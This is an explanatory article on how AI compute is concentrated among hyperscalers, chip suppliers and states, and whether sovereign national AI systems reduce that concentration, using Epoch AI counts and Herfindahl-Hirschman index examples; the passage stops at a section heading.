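# Concentration of AI compute, and whether separate national AI systems reduce it

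## Compute, leverage and national AI systems: the basic terms

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chip purchases, estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called the hyperscalers, held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Critics argue that this gives the companies, and the governments that can command them, too much power over everyone else who needs AI. Many states now pay for their own AI systems, usually called "sovereign AI". Researchers disagree on whether such systems reduce the concentration or move it to chip suppliers, favoured national companies and governments.

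Most AI compute comes from accelerators, chips built for parallel arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, describes how an AI data centre works. Each server combines general-purpose processors with several accelerators. The general-purpose processors run the main program and send small pieces of work, typically matrix operations, to the accelerators, whose many cores carry them out at the same time. Fast links between the chips let them share a single job. An AI data centre differs from an ordinary one mainly in having more accelerators and faster links.

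Because accelerators differ in performance, analysts convert them into a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate of who holds the world's AI chips, uses the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is crude because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, and it counts chips awaiting installation the same as chips in use.

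Governments take an interest in compute partly because they can control it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to share, whereas hardware is physical, so an owner can withhold it and an inspector can count it. A large data centre also uses too much power to hide easily, and a few companies dominate several steps of hardware production. The paper gives these as reasons to regulate AI through compute, but lists centralisation of power among the risks of doing so. The properties that help a regulator would equally help a government that wanted to coerce people.

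### The AI stack

The AI stack is the set of supply layers that an AI service depends on. The bottom layer is the equipment for making chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the patterns on the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan uses these machines to produce the large majority of advanced AI chips, which companies such as Nvidia design. Companies such as Equinix operate the data centres that house the chips, and cloud services such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out the computing power. Developers such as OpenAI use this computing power to train models, and applications give users access to the models. For example, Tencent builds its Hunyuan model into WeChat, a Chinese social media service.

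Writers divide the AI supply chain into layers in different ways. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, lists five: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites a version that starts with energy. A single "computing power" layer groups ASML and Nvidia as though they were competitors, although no customer can replace one with the other.

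Some companies now span most of the stack. Frost and colleagues read the annual filings of the large listed American AI firms and found that each worked in an average of two of the five layers in the early 2000s, and more recently in three to four. ASML and TSMC have stayed specialised. OpenAI and Anthropic have too, though less completely; both are frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the best current capability. Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, mapped 1,246 firms in 32 economies onto the same five layers and found that most economies also concentrate on only a few, so a government that wants its own stack will usually start with gaps in some layers.

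### Owning compute, renting it and having power over its owner

A frontier developer does not have to own the chips it uses. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, but nearly all of that capacity is listed under OpenAI's suppliers when chips are counted by owner. The user chooses what to train, but the owner decides, within the contract, whether the user keeps the machines. Google is both an owner and a user. It divides its chips among its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, its other products and outside customers, including Anthropic, a competitor.

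A government can have power over a data centre without owning or renting any part of it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two grounds for this in international law. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens inside its borders. Under the nationality principle, it also has jurisdiction over its own companies when they act abroad. A company's nationality can therefore be a jurisdictional hook, a legal link through which a state can claim authority over a facility in another country. If an American company runs a data centre in Kenya, Kenya can claim authority because the building is there, and the United States can claim it because the operator is American.

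The United States and China have both passed laws that oblige their companies to answer government requests for data wherever the data are stored. A legal claim does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues point out that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) considers the data centre's location, its owner's nationality and the nationality of the accelerator's vendor.

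### Leverage, and the two claims about it

Leverage is the power to change another party's conduct by denying it something it needs, or by setting the price, attaching conditions or monitoring use. Denial is the most visible form. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey of products that companies sell as sovereign AI, reports that US export controls on Nvidia chips significantly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. A supplier has leverage over price when switching to a competitor is expensive. A customer whose software runs on Nvidia's chips must rewrite much of its code to move to AMD or Intel, so Nvidia can raise its price by roughly the cost of switching before the customer has a reason to leave.

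A supplier conditions access when it asks for something besides money in return. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Iceland traded high-quality national data for access to OpenAI's technology in a project to preserve the Icelandic language. Monitoring requires no threat. Cloud software records which customer uses which machines for billing, and a government with power over the provider may be able to demand those records. These cases show how leverage can work but do not prove abuse, since Iceland got help with its language and Kazakhstan met delay, which is milder than refusal.

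The first claim to test is that a few firms hold too much leverage of this kind. Part of the case for it comes from Frost and colleagues, who judge that the largest AI firms can now set the terms on which others get critical inputs. They also describe fierce competition among those firms and economies of scale, so "too much" has to mean too much compared with a realistic alternative.

The second claim concerns the proposed remedy, a national stack, which is a set of layers that a state owns, funds or directs to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. Supporters expect it to reduce the leverage that foreigners hold, while sceptics reply that the leverage only changes hands. Meinhardt and colleagues examined the sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI and concluded that these often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the sellers. Smaller companies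 offer alternatives, but most of those also build on foreign technology. Nvidia, which sells chips for national AI systems, has done much to spread the idea of sovereign AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience in November 2023 that every country needs to build its own.

A national AI system can also shift leverage over citizens from a foreign company to a domestic ministry, which then sets the terms of use. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is AI sovereignty possible?* that national systems can become tools of digital authoritarianism.

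### Three measures of concentration

People disagree partly because they measure different things. One measure is how ownership of the world's compute is divided among companies. Another is how much choice a user in one country has, such as a hospital that wants to replace its AI supplier. A third is concentration among suppliers further up the stack, where competing cloud companies may all buy from the same chip designer. A policy can improve one of these measures and worsen another.

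The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with market shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, whose squares add up to an index of 2,600 (900 + 900 + 400 + 400). Squaring gives larger shares more weight. The index approaches zero when there are many small suppliers and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. For merger policy, the department's *Guideline 1* treats a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. This threshold is a convention, which the authorities raised in 2010 and later restored.

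Suppose ten countries of equal size buy AI services from five global firms, each with a fifth of every national market. The index is 5 × 20² = 2,000 in each country and worldwide. Each country then sets up a national monopoly and closes its market to foreign firms. Every monopoly has 10% of the world market, so the worldwide index falls to 10 × 10² = 1,000. The Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the same figure for ten equal widget makers. By that measure, the world has gone from highly concentrated to the bottom of the moderate range. Inside each country, however, one firm now has the whole market, so the index has risen to 100² = 10,000 and a hospital that could choose among five suppliers has only one. If a single company supplies all the accelerators both before and after the change, the index for chips stays at 10,000.

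The index has two weaknesses here. First, it depends on how the analyst defines the market. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (Snyder, 2024) illustrates this with Jeff Bezos's 2020 testimony to Congress that Amazon accounted for less than 1% of a $25 trillion global market. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90%, but that market excludes Google's TPUs. Second, the index counts companies, and one government may be able to command several of them. If all five global firms in the example had their headquarters in one country, an index based on the governments able to command them would be 10,000 from the start. Many states have a similar worry today, because the most viable rivals of the big American suppliers are other American companies, as Meinhardt and colleagues note.

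### Isolated, partial and pooled national systems

The ten monopolies are isolated national stacks, whose users cannot readily switch to foreign systems. "Isolated" here refers to this lack of choice, not to a disconnected network. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell "air-gapped" clouds, which run apart from the company's global network and mostly serve defence and other sensitive work. Such a cloud protects against a remote shutdown, but the customer still depends on the seller's technology. Tanner and colleagues call isolation at every layer structurally infeasible for almost any country, because choke points occur all the way from minerals to models. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, whose donors include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, denies that donations influence its findings.

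Most national stacks are partial, meaning that the country controls some layers and foreign companies supply others. India, one of CSET's cases, develops its own language models but relies on American chips and clouds. In France, the defence and technology group Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's technology. Having a French company operate the cloud is meant to protect data from American law, but the cloud still depends on Google's technology. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act as having four tiers, with requirements for European ownership and location that vary with how sensitive the infrastructure is.

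The word "sovereign" is applied to data and cloud services as well as AI. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) separates sovereign AI from data sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data, and from cloud sovereignty, which concerns where a service is hosted and who has access. Singh and Sengupta (2025) observe in *Sovereign AI* that a localisation rule, which requires data to be stored within the country, does not stop a foreign company from managing that data.

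Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, also use a planning model in which a government chooses its level of openness, O, from 0 (isolation) to 1. The benefits, g ln(1 + kO), grow more slowly as openness increases, while the harm from exposure, pO, grows at a constant rate. The model weights the benefits by 1 − α and the harm by λ, so full isolation is best only if λp is at least as large as (1 − α)gk, meaning that even a small step towards openness would do more harm than good. Singh and Sengupta favour an intermediate level for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. However, the shapes of the curves are assumptions, and under the same equations isolation would be best for a government that feared exposure enough.

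A partial system can add a supplier without removing any. Suppose each of the ten countries opens a national provider that competes with the five global firms on equal terms. With six equal shares, the index falls to 1,667 in each country and to about 1,417 worldwide. But if a national provider takes more than a third of its home market and the global firms split the rest equally, the index there rises back above 2,000. A state that favours its national provider in procurement could push it past that share without shutting out foreign providers.

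In a pooled system, several countries share computing capacity. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes pooled compute as a fallback that is large enough to make dependence reversible but much smaller than a full stack. Even if few customers used this reserve day to day, it could weaken a supplier's threat to cut off service, an effect that market shares would not reflect. The member countries would instead depend on one another and on their chip suppliers.

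| Hypothetical arrangement | HHI worldwide | HHI in each country | HHI for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five global firms | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Ten isolated national monopolies | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Five global firms and a national provider in each country, with equal shares | 1,417 | 1,667 | 10,000 |
| Five global firms and one pooled provider, with equal shares | 1,667 | 1,667 | 10,000 |

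### The kinds of evidence

Real markets are less tidy, and each kind of evidence about them answers a different question. Chip counts show who owns compute, within wide margins of error, and economic studies suggest why so few firms lead. Evidence on whether an owner would use its leverage comes from threat analyses, which offer argument and expert judgement, and from past cut-offs of AI and cloud services. The claim about national stacks draws on surveys that trace where their chips, clouds and models come from, and on case studies of what particular governments got for their money. Formal models show what follows from their assumptions. Histories of oil, aircraft and satellite navigation record how states dealt with earlier dependence on goods that only partly resemble compute. Policy proposals describe arrangements that mostly do not exist yet, so they can be checked for consistency and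 cost but seldom against results.

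## Counts of who owns AI compute

Public data on AI hardware are incomplete, and large buyers rarely disclose how many chips they have. Epoch AI therefore uses earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports to estimate how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, then attributes those chips to owners (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*).

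Nvidia's chips are the hardest to assign to owners, because Nvidia has the most varied customers. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia have estimated how that half splits, with Microsoft at about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024, Meta at 11%, and Amazon and Google at 8% each. Epoch AI compares this split with the companies' capital spending. It raised Meta's share to about 13% for 2025, because at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing investment, which is hard to believe during an AI boom. It also adds 3 to 6% to the hyperscalers' chip counts, because big buyers pay less per chip.

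Epoch AI uses a simpler rule for other chips. It assigns all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. CoreWeave publishes its power capacity and, for some years, its chip count, so the estimate of its fleet can be checked. At typical rental prices, the fleet that Epoch AI estimates would have earned CoreWeave about $4.9 billion in 2025, and the company reported $5.1 billion. The estimates for Google and Amazon can't be checked this way, because the companies' capital spending also pays for their own chips and, at Amazon, for warehouses.

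Some of the inputs to Epoch AI's count are weak. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, so the count includes chips weeks or months before they are in operation. Few analysts cover Oracle. Meta's share of AMD's chips could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Epoch AI also credits a data centre to the technology company behind it even when outside investors own part of the site, as they do at xAI's Colossus 2.

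For national AI systems, the biggest gap in Epoch AI's count is the category "Other", which holds roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute. It includes dozens of smaller cloud companies and most of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". That segment brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Governments tend to promote these projects while companies own the hardware. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the category, so its count cannot show how much compute national projects have gained.

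An owner's share of compute also depends on how compute is measured. Epoch AI has built a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through long tasks. According to a Russian news report on the results, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's peak compute in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity on the new index. Owners with many Blackwell chips would gain share under that measure, and Google, which relies mostly on TPUs, might lose some. However, in a test of the index with the model Kimi K3, the newest Blackwell system reached only about half the predicted throughput.

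### The share of the five largest owners

In the current edition of Epoch AI's data, the hyperscalers' share rises from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Earlier figures were lower. The newsletter announcing the dataset gave "about two-thirds", up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The launch post, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), is dated 6 April but now reads "over 70%", so the figure of "over 60%" for the end of 2025 is out of date. The estimated level has moved by three or four points between editions. The rise since early 2024 is more robust, at seven or eight points in both.

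Google is the largest owner, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total. Its TPUs account for nearly 4 million of these (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Meta owns roughly a tenth of the world total. CoreWeave, probably the largest owner of Nvidia chips after the hyperscalers, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or 4%. Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

These shares are enough to put bounds on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Google's quarter leaves 46% for the other four hyperscalers. The index is lowest if they split it equally and everyone else is tiny:

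25² + 4 × 11.5² = 1,154

It is highest if Microsoft is as large as Google, Meta has 10%, a single company holds the remaining 11%, and the 29% outside the group belongs to owners with 5% each, which adds at most 5 × 29 = 145:

25² + 25² + 10² + 11² + 145 = 1,616

Both values fall below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. The true value is probably near the lower bound. A fifth of Nvidia's sales would give Microsoft about 14% of world compute, well short of a quarter.

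AI compute is much more concentrated when counted by government than by company. All five hyperscalers are American, so their combined 71% share gives an index of at least 5,041 (71²) when owners are grouped by the state that can command them. Including CoreWeave, xAI or any other American company would raise it further. Someone worried about a single firm's pricing power and someone worried about the US government's control can therefore reasonably disagree, from the same data, about how concentrated compute is.

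### Owners and users

Much of this hardware does not serve frontier developers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and the systems that choose adverts and posts for Google's and Meta's users. The essay's author calls it more tentative than Epoch AI's usual data.

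In September, Epoch AI published newer estimates for the same date, with 90% intervals. They cover only the largest American developers. SpaceXAI is the current name for xAI, which merged with SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
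| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The last column depends on how long chips take to install. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, but only about 12 million if it takes six. The five medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million and 51% of 12 million. The combined share is therefore probably, but not certainly, under half.

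The estimates also differ in quality. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's chips from the company's disclosure that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives almost the same number of chips, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, growth late in the year or a bad guess by OpenAI could explain the mismatch. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide their chips.

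These figures go out of date quickly. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The leading developers have been growing faster. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In an example from the May essay, two developers together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. The essay presents this as an illustration, since chip production would have to keep pace.

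The division between owners and users of compute is also changing. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, Google's partner in making them, and will own those chips instead of renting them. It has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

### "Three or four companies", layer by layer

Critics often say that three or four companies control AI. The description fits some layers of the stack much better than others.

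The bottom of the AI chip supply chain is highly concentrated. ASML has no rival in extreme ultraviolet lithography, and TSMC makes about 90% of leading-edge AI chips, according to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from WireScreen, which sells ownership data. South Korea accounts for about 6%, the United States for 3% and China for 1%. TSMC's share alone brings the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration for fabrication to about 8,100, out of a maximum of 10,000.

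Nvidia's share of accelerator design again depends on whether TPUs are counted. WireScreen, which leaves them out, puts Nvidia's share of discrete GPUs at about 92%. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts its share of the accelerator market at over 80%. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents, or about 65% of the total. Google's TPUs made up about 20%, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei supplied most of the rest. The concentration index for these chips is roughly 4,700 to 4,900. However, Google kept almost all its TPUs until 2026 and rented them out through its own cloud, so a company or government that wanted to buy chips outright had fewer alternatives to Nvidia than the index suggests.

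For cloud services, "three or four" is close to right. Epoch AI names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as almost certainly the three largest AI clouds, with Oracle and CoreWeave also renting out large fleets. Meta has a tenth of world compute but no cloud division, so customers can't rent its chips. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University report in which nine companies control about 70% of the market for AI computing hubs. American companies run 87 of those hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. These figures may look less concentrated than Epoch AI's because a hub count gives small and huge sites equal weight.

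The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google set every record on it between March 2023 and September 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic set another on 9 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Within the group, though, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a settled monopoly. The leaders are also close in capability. Bogaart and colleagues estimate only a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A change of leader may therefore make little difference to a customer.

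Records also exclude models that are good enough to use but not the best. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. Customers who can accept that delay have more suppliers to choose from. So far they do not seem to have spread their money widely, since China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

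| Layer | Leading suppliers or owners | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Leading-edge AI chip fabrication | TSMC, about 90% | At least 8,100 |
| Accelerators sold by the end of 2025 | Nvidia, about 65%; Google, about 20% | 4,700–4,900 |
| Ownership of compute | Google, about 25%; all five hyperscalers, 71% | 1,150–1,620 |
| AI cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | No published shares |
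| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | No published shares |

The layers furthest from the user are the most concentrated and the ones a new national system is least likely to replace. Few firms lead at each layer, and only Google is among the leaders in accelerator design, compute ownership, cloud services and models.

### How much the United States and China hold

Another common claim is that the United States and China together hold 90% of the world's AI computing power. GZERO Media repeats it, and MUFG splits the total into 75% for the United States and 15% for China. The numbers match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the United States accounted for about 75% of the performance in its dataset of large computing clusters and China for 15%.

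The paper presents these figures as shares of its dataset, but later versions drop that qualification. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that Epoch AI's cluster database covers 10 to 20% of the world's GPU cluster performance. A 90% share of such a sample accounts for only 9 to 18% of the world's total, and the rest is inferred from the clusters that researchers could find. Chinese clusters are harder to find than American ones, so Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

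A newer estimate from Epoch AI, published in October 2026, uses trade records to track AI chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so trade records show where they go next. By this method, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were less powerful on average. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, the American share was between 60 and 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

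Smuggling could explain the gap between China's 10% and the 5% that Epoch AI assigns to Chinese owners. The 5% leaves out chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates these separately at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to roughly 7 to 13%. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, towards the top of Epoch AI's range, at the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI found at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

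Chinese companies also use chips that never enter China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026 came from data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. Customs records count these chips as Malaysian or Singaporean.

The United States and China together received about 82% of the compute in the customs data. The rest of the world received about 18%, nearly twice the 10% implied by the 90% claim. Those other countries may control much less than 18%, because American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent space in other foreign data centres.

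## Economic analysis of why so few firms lead

Building an AI model costs a great deal upfront, while serving each additional customer costs little. Korinek and Vipra (2024) start their account of the market in *Concentrating Intelligence* from this difference. They divide the costs of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, into three parts. Pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of data, costs the same however many people later use the model. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular job, adds a much smaller fixed cost for each job. Only the third part, the cost of running the model, grows with use.

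The compute for pre-training Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023. Spending on frontier training runs had been growing about 3.1-fold a year, and at that rate a frontier run in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion. Korinek and Vipra warn against extending such trends too far. Cost estimates also usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens, the syllable-sized pieces of text that a model produces, and analysts thought this was close to the cost of generating them.

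### What it costs to enter the market

A hypothetical developer shows what these costs mean for a newcomer. Suppose it spends $4 billion a year on developing models and $100 a year on serving each user. With N users, its average cost per user is:

$100 + $4 billion / N

An established firm with 200 million users has an average annual cost of $120 per user, compared with $500 for a newcomer with 10 million users. If the newcomer matches a price of $120, it loses $380 on each user, or $3.8 billion a year, until it grows. It therefore needs investors who will keep believing in that growth for long enough to fund the losses.

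Real budgets can be much larger. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. That sum covers both running and developing models, so it overstates the fixed cost, but it gives a rough idea of what a competitor has to spend.

High fixed costs also limit how many developers a market can support. Suppose customers pay $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $20 billion a year on developing new models. At most five developers can break even. If development costs triple, the limit falls to three if the surplus doubles, but rises to six if it quadruples. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster, so their theory does not predict a monopoly.

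Fierce price competition can concentrate the market further. When products are nearly interchangeable, sellers undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving a customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of 2024 was close to it. At such prices, firms can't recover the cost of training. Some then run out of money or sell themselves, and the survivors can raise prices. This happened with many digital platforms. Korinek and Vipra suggest that rising costs also led to several deals in 2024, including one in which Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection $650 million for a licence and hired most of its staff.

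However, a rich newcomer can still enter the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model was among the top three on a leaderboard of users' preferences. This is good evidence that a newcomer with enough money could get close to the frontier. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer can earn the money back, and xAI has since rented one of its largest data centres to Anthropic.

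### Scarce chips and the revenue to buy them

A newcomer with enough money may still have to wait for chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates concentration at each step of the supply chain. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI processor, and TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins the two. These suppliers cannot expand quickly. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) expects severe shortages until at least the end of 2027 and says the largest buyers have already signed multi-year contracts. Smaller European buyers therefore have to take the price they are offered. ICLE uses this to argue against European sovereignty rules, but the shortage would also hold back a government trying to build a national system.

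Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes. Few national programmes could outbid Anthropic, which will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. That is more than it spent on all its compute in 2025, and possibly well above the usual price.

Anthropic can pay for compute because its models sell. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending reportedly doubled in the next quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. A successful model brings in revenue and investment, which pay for the compute to train a better one. Korinek and Vipra describe a second feedback loop, in which a developer uses its best model to help write the next. If each improvement is not much harder than the last, the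 leader could pull further ahead.

Some of the forces that produced dominant digital platforms are weaker in AI. A social network becomes more useful when friends join, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when other people subscribe. Developers can train on their users' data, but Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can benefit more from extra data than the leader when returns diminish quickly. Growth also has a financial limit. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year and already takes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers investing the most. Once the top developers use most of the world's compute, they can no longer grow by taking a larger share of it.

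### Deals between developers and cloud companies

Developers that could not afford their own data centres turned to companies that had them. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on three such partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total in return for equity, a share of revenue and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The staff warned that the deals could affect other companies' access to computing resources. All three cloud companies also develop their own models, so they compete with the developers they supply.

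Economists have arguments for and against such deals. When a supplier and its customer each add a profit margin, the final price is higher than if one company did both jobs, so integration can make AI cheaper. A long-term partnership also makes it safer for a cloud company to build a data centre around one customer's needs. The main danger is foreclosure, where a company that controls an essential input withholds it from competitors. Korinek and Vipra thought Microsoft could "strangle" OpenAI, because Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was building competing models. In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority listed restricted access to critical inputs and partnerships that extend existing dominance among the main risks to competition.

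The FTC report's legal weight is uncertain. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Seven months later, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the report's significance under the Trump administration unclear (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

The deals have changed more than the law. OpenAI no longer depends on one cloud company. It signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, in addition to its other suppliers. In April, Anthropic expanded its contracts with Amazon and Google by several gigawatts and added CoreWeave. A single cloud company would now find it harder to cripple either developer by withholding compute. But a developer cannot move a gigawatt of work to another supplier in a week, and the new suppliers are also American.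 Epoch AI notes that the cloud companies also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, so they remain important as sellers too.

### Evidence of competition

Prices are the best evidence against the idea of a settled oligopoly. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, a fall of at least 78% a year. Its models also improved, so the price of a fixed level of capability fell even faster. The figures end in November 2024, before the recent rise in GPU rental prices. However, more expensive compute does not necessarily make AI more expensive, because better software can get more work out of each chip.

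Open-weight models put further pressure on prices. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one without paying for its pre-training, so companies that host the same model compete mainly on running costs. A closed developer can then charge extra only for its model's advantages, such as the six- to seven-month lead the best closed models have in cyber capabilities.

Usage is also more evenly spread than talk of three or four companies suggests. Akimitsu uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, and finds a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,150 for model providers in July 2026. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of the activity. Akimitsu acknowledges that this is a snapshot of one platform. People who use a routing service can also switch models easily, unlike a company that has built its software around one supplier. OpenRouter's figures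 also measure use rather than revenue, and Chinese developers are far behind in revenue.

### Pricing power and the power to deny access

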